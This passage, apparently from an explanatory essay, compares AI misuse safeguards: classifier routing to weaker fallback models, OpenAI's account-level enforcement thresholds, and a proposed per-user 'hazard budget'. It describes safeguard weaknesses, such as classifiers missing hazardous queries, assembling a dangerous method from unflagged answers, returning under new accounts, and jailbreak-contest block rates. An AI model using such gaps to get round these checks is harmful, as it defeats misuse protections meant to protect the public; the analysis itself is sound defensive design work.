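This reverses the arrangement in which a fallback model answers the unflagged queries. It loses that arrangement's protection against hazardous queries that the classifiers miss, because the strongest model answers every unflagged query. Its commercial advantage is that more than 95% of sessions use only the strongest model.

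Anthropic's system is better for a specialist than a budget in one way, because a false flag uses up nothing and the thousandth flagged question is treated like the first. But a specialist who needs the strongest model on a flagged subject can't get it without vetting. A service could combine the two approaches by answering the first c flagged queries with the strong model and later ones with the weaker model, provided the weaker model was safe enough to answer any number of such queries. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as less capable in biology than Fable 5, but Opus 5 may still have the hazardous knowledge.

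**Action against the account.** Repeated flags can also have lasting consequences. When an account reaches certain risk thresholds, OpenAI may review it automatically and sometimes by hand. It may monitor the account more closely, apply stricter limits, suggest vetted access, or suspend or ban the user. For accounts OpenAI considers higher risk, GPT-6 Astra refuses most of the dual-use security work it would normally do. OpenAI also has measures against people who return under new accounts. It asks businesses that build on its models to label their end users so that one person's misuse does not affect the others.

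These thresholds resemble a cutoff, but they count suspected rule violations instead of knowledge released. A user who sends ten forbidden requests and receives ten refusals has learned almost nothing, yet looks worse than someone who has assembled a dangerous method from ten unflagged answers. Enforcement can also depend on intent, which a budget does not measure. OpenAI looks for signs of malice or escalation to more harmful requests, so it can treat two people with the same number of flags differently.

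Enforcement works best against people who keep trying openly. In one public contest, testers who tried to jailbreak GPT-5 were blocked about once every four messages. A review triggered after ten blocks would have caught them after about 40 messages. Such a rule would also limit refusals after a hazard budget's cutoff, which the budget itself does not do.

The two approaches also require different records. To detect attacks spread over many requests, Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days and then deletes nearly all of it. A hazard budget needs only a running total for each user, which the service could keep after deleting the conversations. Deleting them is better for privacy, but reviewers would have no conversations to examine if a user disputed a charge.
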